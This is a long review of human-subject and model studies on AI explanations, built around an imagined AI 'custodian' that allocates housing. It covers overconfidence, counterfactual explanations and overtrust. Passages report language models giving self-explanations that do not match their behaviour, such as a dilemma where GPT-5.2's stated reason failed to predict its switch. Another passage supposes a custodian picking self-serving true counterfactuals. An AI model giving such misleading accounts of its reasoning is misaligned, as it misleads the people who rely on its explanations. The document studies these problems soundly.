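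*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four reasons that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. First, people overestimate how well they will remember what they have observed. Second, they mistake being able to name a system's main parts for knowing how the parts work. For example, someone might know that the custodian looks at flood maps and hospital records but not how it weighs them. Third, people don't know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't tell how far theirs falls short. They don't have this problem with simple facts, such as the capital of Peru. Fourth, most people rarely have to explain anything complicated, so they seldom discover that they can't.

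*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry the sound. Under a custodian, people would be used to making requests and hearing explanations but would seldom have to give one, which could strengthen their illusion of understanding.

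### Loans, explained one at a time

Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who had just received explanations from an AI system. Participants acted as private lenders on a website where a model predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependents. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with each fact coloured red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it.

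The colours stood for feature contributions. A feature contribution is how much one fact about a case raises or lowers the system's prediction. Adding all the contributions to a starting value, which is the same for every case, gives the prediction. For one borrower, the starting value was 32 percent, and having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

Forty people took part over video with a researcher present, and 107 took part online alone. The online group first spent up to five minutes looking at the model's predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, predicted its answers to eight new questions, and saw how they had done. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each step. A 4 meant they thought they knew which facts mattered more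 than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how the facts affected one another.

| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

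The explanations at first made the online group feel that they understood more. By the end, 63 percent of the supervised group and 72 percent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. The online group's final average was below its average before they saw any explanations.

On the eight questions, the supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, while random guessing would have averaged 1.86. So people had learned something, but only enough to answer about one more question correctly than by guessing. The online group was more confident in its predictions than the supervised group, although its answers were further off on average.

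Chromik and colleagues did not give the prediction test to anyone who had seen the model's predictions without explanations. Their study therefore shows that people overrated what they had learned, but not how much of it came from the explanations. Some of the initial rise in the online group's ratings could also have come from spending more time with the model.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how they went wrong. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other facts, then found a borrower who broke the rule. Others remembered striking combinations, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but overlooked another fact, such as gender, that had also affected the prediction. Some assumed that if two dependents raised the risk, one dependent must raise it by less. When they found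 exceptions, they called the model illogical.

All of this follows from explaining cases one at a time. A contribution is exact for one borrower, but the same fact can count for more, less, or even in the opposite direction for a borrower in different circumstances. Someone who generalized from a custodian's explanations of individual decisions could make the same mistake. He might also decide that the custodian was being unreasonable when his own summary of its reasons was wrong.

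### Confidence without accuracy

Talking to a chatbot may add to the illusion. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group had first put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had checked in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The chatbot group's ratings fell furthest short of their predictions. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who received the texts directly.

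Both groups read the same words, so the difference presumably came from how they received them. People might therefore learn less, but feel that they had learned more, from a custodian that answered their questions in conversation than from one that posted the same answers on a notice board.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) with 301 people, longer explanations also made people more confident in a language model's answers, but no better at telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Koch (2026) describes these experiments in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* and suggests that people who read a fluent explanation may also think they understand more themselves, because it is hard to tell understanding an explanation from merely having read it.

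Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI system's answer from that of its explanation. They asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. People got 37 percent right by themselves and 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, they got 49 percent right, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

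The results were quite different for written logic questions from an American law school admission test. Eighty people each answered ten questions with help from an AI system that was right on six. Those who saw only the system's answers got 48.5 percent right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5 percent. The group that saw explanations also did better than the system, partly because they more often found the right answer when the system was wrong.

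A likely reason for the difference is that people can check a written argument line by line more easily than a description of a visual pattern. A custodian's explanation might therefore be more useful when people can check each step. But Cohen and colleagues measured whether people solved the problems, not whether they could predict the AI system. Someone could follow a custodian's argument for closing a road and still be unable to predict which road it will close next.

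### When language models explain themselves

Chromik's explanations came from separate software that analysed the loan model from outside. A custodian would be more likely to explain itself in words, as language models do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help predict the models that give them. They asked 18 language models to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain the answer. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.

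To compare cases where prediction was easy with cases where it was hard, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The man with 20 neighbours would have gone from 11 correct predictions to 13, so his gain would be (0.65 − 0.55)/0.45, or about 22 percent. For the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so the best models' explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors. The gain averaged 43 percent on questions about diabetes, but only 6 percent on moral dilemmas. Many of a custodian's decisions would be about who gets what, and those may be more like the moral dilemmas than the diabetes questions.

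The explanations also seem to contain some self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell for every family of models, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the gain remained, however, so an explanation can help with prediction without reporting what produced the decision.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, the language model GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

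The predictors in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw how the language model GPT-4 had answered a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to an altered version. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. With about 700 predictions in each condition, that is about 14 more correct predictions, too few to rule out chance.

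Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, and the gain was larger for some kinds of question. Accuracy rose from 76 to 82 percent when the new question included additional background facts. Participants did best when the explanation gave a criterion that also applied to the new question, and worse when they relied on a detail that only sounded relevant. One person predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, because it had compared mail carriers to people with more dangerous jobs.

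Language models that took the same test gained much more than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to answer, so some of that gain may have come from guessing more often. Their predictions also matched those of the human participants only about 60 percent of the time, when chance would produce about half. Models are therefore poor substitutes for people in such tests, and there is less reason to assume that people would gain as much as Mayne's predictors did.

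In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how simpler programs would classify texts. The models mostly seemed to work out the correct answer themselves, and explanations changed their predictions only slightly. A model may therefore ignore information in an explanation that a person would have used, so tests that use language models in place of people could also underestimate how helpful explanations are.

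Developers can also train models to explain themselves better. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model that said it would refuse requests involving discrimination, but then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. They rewarded the model when the rules it gave for its behaviour matched what it did. A second model that used these rules to predict the first model's refusals improved from 36 to 92 percent. A custodian trained this way might give much more useful explanations than today's systems do, provided that people could use them as well as the second model did.

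### Explaining the system back

The best-supported remedy is to ask people to explain the system themselves, or to predict new cases, and then show them how they did. In Chromik's supervised group, 48 percent of people lowered their rating of their own understanding after writing an explanation. Only 25 percent of the online group did, and the fall in that group's average rating was not statistically significant. The online group also spent less time writing, about 7 minutes on average compared with 11. Asking people to explain the system may therefore work only when they make an effort.

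Making predictions did not lower ratings in either group, but seeing the results led 45 percent of the supervised group and 67 percent of the online group to lower theirs. Most people in both groups said the whole procedure had helped them judge their own understanding.

A lower rating does not necessarily mean a better mental model, though. One participant thought he would understand the model much better if he could go through the steps again, but the sessions ended before anyone could check. Some evidence suggests that making a judgement first helps in other ways. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants estimated the price before seeing the model's answer, those who could see its formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. Koch also cites von Zahn and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations made people better judges of their own abilities when the explanations brought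 out how the system's reasoning differed from theirs.

A custodian could easily set such exercises. After the man made his 20 predictions, it could show him the 13 he got right and the 7 he got wrong, and he would see that he had been overconfident. But 20 cases would measure his accuracy only to within about 20 percentage points either way, so he couldn't tell whether the explanation had helped him. With 400 past cases, the margin would be about 5 points.

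He might not want to work through 400 cases. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in which people showed very little interest in any explanation of a program whose reasoning they couldn't directly control. People under a custodian would be in much the same position.

The benefit might not carry over to other kinds of decision either. If he did go through all 400, he would know how well he could predict the custodian's answers to requests to move, but not how well he could predict its decisions about medicines or roads. He might become less confident about those predictions too, but none of these experiments tested whether people who discover that they misunderstand one system become less confident about another.

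## What do counterfactual explanations teach, and what do they teach wrongly?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed a decision. When the custodian refused to let a man move to the coast, it gave the risk of flooding as its reason. It could instead have told him that it would have agreed if he had asked for the town on the cliff. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports that researchers have proposed more than 100 ways for a computer to produce such explanations. But it cites a review of 117 papers on the subject, only 21 percent of which included any tests with users.

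### The smallest change that alters a decision

Much of this work follows Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 a year and adds that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets a different answer. It looks for the case x′ that minimises

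λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is the imaginary one, f(x′) is the score the system gives x′, and y′ is the score x′ needs. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and d is the distance between the two cases. The weight λ sets how much a miss matters, and the computer raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The system stays fixed while the computer changes x′.

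Measuring distance takes a common scale, because a year of waiting and a pound of income are not comparable. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that fact, which is the typical gap between one person's value and the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones also favours explanations that change only one or two facts, which are easier to understand.

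Suppose a custodian considers only two facts when a family asks for a larger flat. Each person in the household counts for two points, each year of waiting counts for one, and the custodian approves the request if the total is at least 12.

| Household | People | Years waited | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family | 3 | 4 | 10 | Refused |
| The family, had it waited longer | 3 | 6 | 12 | Granted |
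| The family, had it been larger | 4 | 4 | 12 | Granted |
| The neighbours | 5 | 1 | 11 | Refused |
| The couple upstairs | 2 | 7 | 11 | Refused |

The custodian could truthfully tell the family that it would have got the flat after six years of waiting, or with four members. The computer's choice between these depends on how much waiting times and household sizes vary among other people. If the median absolute deviation (MAD) is four years for waiting and one person for household size, two more years are a distance of 0.5 and one more person is a distance of 1, so the family would be told about the waiting. The number of extra years it is told depends on λ, the weight the search gives to reaching the desired outcome. With λ at 0.1, the search stops at an extra 0.75 years, which is not enough to get the flat. With λ at 1 it reaches about 1.9 years, and with λ at 10 almost exactly two.

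In a district where waiting times vary less, with a MAD of one year, two more years of waiting would be a distance of 2. The same family, under the same rule, would then hear that it needed a fourth member.

Either statement would mislead the family if they took it as a rule for everyone. If they heard that four people would have been enough, they would expect the five neighbours to get a larger flat, but the custodian refuses them. If they heard that six years would have been enough, they would expect the couple upstairs to get one, but the custodian refuses them too.

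A family that heard both statements, and knew that each change was only just enough, could work out that one more person is worth two more years, and then predict both refusals. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of loan applications by Bove and colleagues in which people understood more after exploring several counterfactuals than after exploring one. But two counterfactuals are enough for the family only because the custodian adds up two facts. If it added up 1,000, they would need 1,000 counterfactuals, and even those would not be enough if the facts affected one another. Most research still concerns explanations of single cases, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026).

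A counterfactual explanation can also leave out a factor that affected the decision. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average predicted score. The first search returned impossible values for race, so they reran it with race fixed as white and then as Black. The explanations for the two Black students changed both their exam score and their race, while those for the three white students changed only their exam score, even though the same network scored all five. A white student who read only his own explanation could easily have concluded that race played no part.

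The method's appeal is still easy to understand. A modern system may have millions of internal settings, and Wachter and colleagues doubt that anyone could usefully convey them to a layperson. A counterfactual leaves those settings out. In one sentence, it compares what happened with what the person wanted to happen, and it seems to show what to do next time.

### True statements about an office plant

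Changing a factor that an AI system uses to predict an outcome may not change the outcome itself. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They told 30 of them only that a range of factors are related to salary. They told another 31 that an AI system had used such factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. The other 32 were told this too, and also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

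Tešić and Hahn chose nine factors that differ in how they relate to pay. An advanced degree or a job in a different sector might well raise Tom's salary, but an office plant or a smart watch would not. Expensive clothes, several skiing trips a year and a penthouse are mostly things people buy once they earn more. The other two factors were sleep and expensive haircuts. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, how confident they were of that, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

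People who had read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the changes than either of the other groups. But they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than people who had seen only the system's prediction did. So the counterfactuals seem to have made them more inclined to believe that buying a plant would help, but not to have convinced them that plant owners earn more. The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for the degree and the sector, which people already recommended strongly.

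A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but added a warning for half of each group. The warning told those who read counterfactuals that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it, and that the explanations described only the correlations. Without the warning, counterfactuals again made people more willing to recommend the changes. People who read both the counterfactuals and the warning recommended the changes no more strongly than people who had seen only the prediction.

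Tešić and Hahn made up their explanations, but a real system could easily produce the one about the plant. Suppose a firm has 100 managers, 80 of whom have a plant, and 100 other staff, 20 of whom have one. Eighty percent of the managers and 30 percent of the others earn at least £30,000, whether or not they have a plant. Of the 100 plant owners, 70 earn that much (64 managers and 6 others), compared with 40 of the 100 people without a plant. A system given only information about who had a plant would predict a high salary for the owners and a low one for everybody else. The explanation that it would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had owned a plant would be true, but buying one would not raise his salary.

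ΔP in this firm is 0.70 − 0.40, or 0.30, for the same reason that the woman's candles seemed to bring her visitors. But she had to light candles for many evenings before her records misled her, and Skinner's pigeons needed repeated feedings, while Tom's friends needed only one sentence to recommend a plant. If he bought one on their advice, a true statement would have led him to perform a ritual that no pay rise had ever followed, and he could cite an AI system in its defence. However, the experiment measured only what people would recommend, and some may have thought that a plant could do no harm.

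Unlike this system, a custodian would make decisions as well as predictions. If it really allocates flats by the points rule, a fourth member does get the family its flat, so believing this is not superstition. Explanations of its forecasts would be riskier. Suppose it tells a woman that it would have predicted a longer life for her if she had owned a dog. That could be true just because healthy people are more likely to get dogs. She might then get one for her heart, and the explanation would have given her no reason not to.

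The custodian might know which of its facts are causes and which are only signs, and could then say so each time. That would be better than the warning in the experiment, which covered all nine factors alike and so gave people who took it seriously as much reason to doubt the effect of the degree as that of the plant. Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as large an effect on subjects people know less about than salaries, which would include much of what a custodian decides.

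### More popular than useful

People can recommend a plant without misunderstanding the system, so Warren and colleagues tested understanding directly. They told 127 people about an app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app applied a standard formula to the person's weight and gender, how many units of alcohol they had drunk, over how long, and whether their stomach was full. Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group got a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The third group saw only the app's answer. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

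| Explanation | Correct answers, all 80 cases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People gave nearly four more correct answers out of 80 with counterfactual explanations than with none. The advantage over causal explanations was too small to rule out chance, but people were much more satisfied with counterfactuals and trusted the app more. Causal explanations improved accuracy slightly over no explanation, and people liked them least. Warren and colleagues suggest that people saw nothing new in them because the explanations only repeated a number already on the screen.

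Between the first 40 cases and the last 40, people got better at judging by gender and by whether the stomach was full. They did not get better at judging by weight, units or drinking time, whatever explanation they had received. People seem to find it harder to learn the effect of a quantity than the effect of a factor with only two categories. Much of what a custodian weighs, such as flood risk or years of waiting, is a quantity, so its effect would be harder to learn.

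*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect more from counterfactual explanations than from causal ones. When people hear that John was over the limit because he drank many units of alcohol, they at first imagine only that. When they hear that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer, they imagine both what happened and the alternative. Eye-tracking studies support this, since people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both. A counterfactual therefore gives people more information to work with, though keeping it in mind takes more effort.

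Celar and Byrne ran four experiments with more than 700 people in all. In the first, 177 people rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases and then predicted the decisions in 16 others. Some used the drink-driving app, and others used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, which reused the same cases under unfamiliar labels. With both apps, people rated counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but their predictions were no more accurate or confident. They predicted 66 percent of decisions correctly with the familiar app and 56 percent with the unfamiliar one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Everyone received one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment does not show how much either kind taught them.

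In the second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 new participants to imagine that the later cases described themselves, and to say whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactuals made choices that agreed with the app more often overall, though they did better on eight of the 16 cases and worse on six. Celar and Byrne found that counterfactuals helped more when the app's verdict was good, and causal explanations helped more when it was bad. In both situations, the explanation that mentioned being over the limit or unsafe worked better.

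Most proposals for counterfactual explanations concern refusals, which are bad news. If this pattern held under a custodian, someone whose request it refused might choose better next time after hearing the reason for the refusal than after hearing what would have led it to approve the request. It would be rash to rely on this, because the pattern comes from a follow-up analysis of 16 cases in which a bad verdict meant danger rather than disappointment.

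In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less put people over the limit. After 16 such examples, people who used the drink-driving app still mostly relied on what they knew about alcohol and agreed with the app only 42 or 43 percent of the time. People who used the chemical app agreed with it 52 or 53 percent of the time and rated the reversed explanations as more helpful than the drink-driving group did. Neither kind of explanation had an advantage. It seems that a few explanations can't easily overturn what people already believe about a subject, and that people with no beliefs about it have nothing to check an explanation against.

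### Advice that people can try out

Counterfactuals have helped more in a game, which *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) describes. Players choose a mix of plants to feed a pack of aliens, without knowing which plants are nutritious. A machine learning model calculates how much the pack grows or shrinks. A game lasts 12 rounds, and the best players earn a bonus.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, had 161 people play the game in four groups. At regular intervals, one group learned which choice would have given a better result, another learned which would have given a worse one, a third learned both, and the fourth got no explanations. In an interview for AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl says that the first group came to produce more aliens than any other, followed by the group that received both kinds of explanation. People shown better choices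 were also better at telling relevant plants from irrelevant ones than people shown worse choices, so they had not just been copying the answers.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) used the same game to compare the closest counterfactuals with ones chosen to be more plausible, and people learned more from the closest. This supports Wachter and colleagues' search for the smallest change, at least when the subject is invented and players don't know what a plausible diet would be.

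The game's results probably differ from the salary experiment's in large part because the model that gave the advice also determined how many aliens there would be, so the advice was true of the outcome as well as of the model. Players could also follow the advice in the next round and see what happened. Under a custodian, someone who regularly asks for afternoons off could try one suggestion after another in the same way, but a family that asks for a larger flat once in ten years could not.

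Players who were told what would have been better did not rate their explanations as more usable than the other groups did. Even people who had received no explanations gave similar ratings. The players did not notice that one kind of explanation had taught them more. In Celar and Byrne's first experiment, people also misjudged explanations, preferring one kind although it taught them no more. A custodian that chose its explanations by asking people which ones they found helpful could therefore choose ones that teach them less.

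A custodian might instead let people choose their own counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if they had waited longer or lived elsewhere. Kölmel and colleagues tested something similar with 64 students, mostly from technical subjects. The students had half an hour to work out how a program used five facts, labelled A to E, to sort cases into two classes. Only A, B and C mattered. Everyone could ask for as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. For one group, the search for counterfactuals always worked the same way. For another, its settings changed at random each time, making some facts more likely to vary and excluding others. The last group controlled those settings with sliders.

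| Measure | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Own rating of understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, and found the work more frustrating and demanding. The study did not find that they learned more, though with only about 20 people in each group it could have missed a difference. They often used the sliders to leave facts out, perhaps to make the problem manageable. The students with fixed settings thought they understood the program best, which Kölmel and colleagues suspect was an illusion. But those students did at least as well as the others on the test, so it is equally possible that the sliders made people underrate what they had learned.

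Because there were only five facts and a simple rule, people may have had little left to learn from the sliders. People who could question a custodian about thousands of facts would have more to gain from choosing the questions, but they would also be far more likely to lose track of what to ask.

### What a refusal would leave out

In the alien game, players could change any plant without affecting the others. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that changes in real life are less isolated, and that counterfactual explanations are useful only under four assumptions: that a change in a fact corresponds to something the person can do, that the spread of the data shows how large each change is, that the advice can ignore the rest of the person's life, and that the system is stable, gives yes-or-no answers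 and always responds in the same direction when a given factor increases. Suppose the custodian has told the family of three that it would have got the larger flat with a fourth member.

The family could add "a fourth member" in different ways, such as having a baby or inviting a grandmother to live with them. If the custodian restarts the waiting period whenever an adult moves in, inviting the grandmother would lower their score from 10 points to 8, because they would gain two points for her and lose four for the years they had waited. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a borrower who is advised to raise his income and does so by changing jobs. The lender also considers how long he has been in his job, so it may turn him down again. The advice was correct only if everything else stayed the same, and nobody told him what had to stay the same.

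The district's waiting times determined whether the family heard about a fourth member or two more years of waiting. Those times have nothing to do with how hard either change would be for the family. A young couple might wait two years without much trouble, while two years would be too late for someone who wants room to nurse a dying father. Barocas and colleagues would measure distance by how much money, effort or time a change would take for the particular person, but a lender rarely knows that.

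The lender also rarely knows what else the person wants. An applicant who hears that he should have been in his job longer might turn down a better one and lose more than the loan was worth. To give advice that suits his whole life, the lender would have to find out about his health, his family and his plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people to respect their choices. A custodian that provided for every part of people's lives would probably know most of these things. It could give much better advice than a bank, but only because people had already given up the privacy that Barocas and colleagues want to protect.

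People may also wrongly assume that if a change helps, more of it will help too. A lender's model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more, so someone who followed its advice to stay longer could stay too long and end up worse off. If the family had twins, the custodian might decide that five people need a house and move them to a longer queue. Most decisions also have more than two possible outcomes. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who learns how to qualify for a loan but does not realise that a different change would have got her a lower interest rate. The family might likewise learn how to get a flat on the tenth floor, when they would have preferred to wait for one with a garden. The explanation could also become outdated if the custodian changed its rule before the baby arrived.

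A more careful custodian could avoid many of these mistakes by working out the consequences of actual plans, such as having a baby or inviting the grandmother. The bias that comes from mentioning only what people can change would be harder to avoid. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual may conceal that a decision depended largely on something fixed, such as race, and lead people to think their fate was in their own hands, which would be an illusion of control. Under a custodian, someone might hear hundreds of explanations over a lifetime, all about things he could have done differently, and hardly ever hear that what he did made no difference.

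American credit law instead requires lenders to give rejected applicants the actual principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. These may be vague, such as "length of employment", and the applicant may be unable to do anything about them. But she learns what counted against her, whereas a counterfactual would show her what was easiest to change. A custodian could give both by telling the family that it had refused mainly because the district has few large flats, and then saying what would have changed the decision.

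The custodian would still have to choose what to add. Barocas and colleagues worry that a lender with several true counterfactuals will pick the one that earns it the most, for example by telling an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan. Similarly, a custodian could tell families that they needed a fourth member if it wanted more children in the district, or that they needed to wait two more years if it did not. A family told only one of these couldn't know that the other was also true.

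## When do explanations lead people to accept decisions they should doubt?

Overtrust means accepting a system's decision or advice when it is wrong or against one's interest. A reason can encourage overtrust by making a bad decision look settled. For example, a family told that it was refused a flat because it needed a fourth member may start planning for a baby and never ask whether the custodian should have refused.

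Researchers usually measure overtrust by giving people an adviser that makes known mistakes and counting how often they go along with them:

overtrust = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers given

If an adviser is wrong about 10 cases and someone follows it on 7 of them, the overtrust rate is 70 percent. Some of those 7 may be mistakes the person would have made anyway. With only two possible answers, someone who ignored the adviser and guessed would agree with about half of its errors. The rate also means little unless researchers report how often people accept correct answers, because someone who rejects everything never overtrusts.

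### Reasons that work whether or not they are right

Early studies are weak evidence that explanations improve decisions. People who were given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, but the AI systems were far more accurate than the people, so following the advice blindly would also have helped. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, people with the AI 75 percent, and the AI alone 87 percent.

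Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

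On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 percent right, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89 percent, and people who also saw an explanation of the answer got 88 percent. The last two scores are close, but on both the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, a review might open with praise and end in disappointment. If the AI wrongly called it positive and highlighted the praise, a reader could easily accept that answer without reading the rest.

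The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about those, people who saw its explanation did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was because the AI made most of its mistakes on reviews that people found easy, so they noticed the errors and became wary. A custodian's mistakes would seldom be so easy to notice.

The result on Bansal's law questions differed from that of Cohen and colleagues, whose participants did much better with explanations. This may be partly because Cohen's comparison group saw only the AI's answer, while Bansal's also saw its confidence. The explanations may also have contributed. Bansal's team wrote an argument of at most about two sentences for whichever answer the AI gave, right or wrong, which left readers little to check.

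Bansal and colleagues also tried adding an argument for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence in its first was low. People then agreed with those first answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. People can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of explanation affected how often participants followed the AI's predictions but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Participants seemed to agree less often when the explanation was heavily persuasive than when it was milder.

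### Reasons with nothing in them

People might accept wrong answers just because they come with something that looks like an explanation. The classic evidence is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), in which the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person asked to copy five pages, 60 percent of people agreed if given no reason, and 94 percent agreed if told the person was in a rush. But 93 percent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

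The effect disappeared when the favour was larger, at 20 pages. 24 percent of people agreed when given no reason and 24 percent when given the empty one, while the real reason still raised agreement to 42 percent. People seem to have listened to the reason once the favour mattered to them. The experiment measured only whether people would do a stranger a favour, which they can do without believing anything.

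In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect with software that recommended food. They divided 30 people into three groups, which received real explanations, empty ones or none. People given empty explanations reported about as much trust in the software as people given real ones. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference, and it didn't test whether they would follow bad advice.

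Other experiments found that poor explanations reduced people's trust in an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations that did not reflect how it worked than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them.

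If a custodian told people "we refused your request because it did not qualify", they might therefore accept that explanation when the request was for an afternoon off, but probably not when it was for a home. Explanations are more worrying when they make sense, concern something important, and support a wrong decision. A custodian could give such an explanation without meaning to deceive anyone.

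### When checking costs less than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people overtrust AI partly because they choose to save effort. A person given an AI's answer can accept it, solve the problem herself, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting the answer takes no effort but risks an error. Solving the problem herself avoids the AI's errors but may take a long time. Checking is worthwhile only if the explanation makes it much quicker than solving the problem.

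Their argument is in words, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose an AI picks the right exit from a maze 80 percent of the time, and a right answer is worth 30 minutes of effort to the player. For simplicity, assume that solving and checking never fail. Accepting the AI's answer is then worth 0.8 × 30, or 24 minutes. Solving the maze herself is worth 30 minutes minus the time it takes. Checking the AI's answer is worth 30 minutes minus both the time to check and one-fifth of the time to solve, because one time in five she finds an error and has to solve the maze herself.

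| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze: 1 minute to solve, 1 to check | 24 | 29 | 28.8 |
| Hard maze: 10 minutes to solve, 8 to check | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard maze: 10 minutes to solve, 1 to check | 24 | 20 | 27 |
| Hard maze, 8 minutes to check, answer worth 60 | 48 | 50 | 50 |

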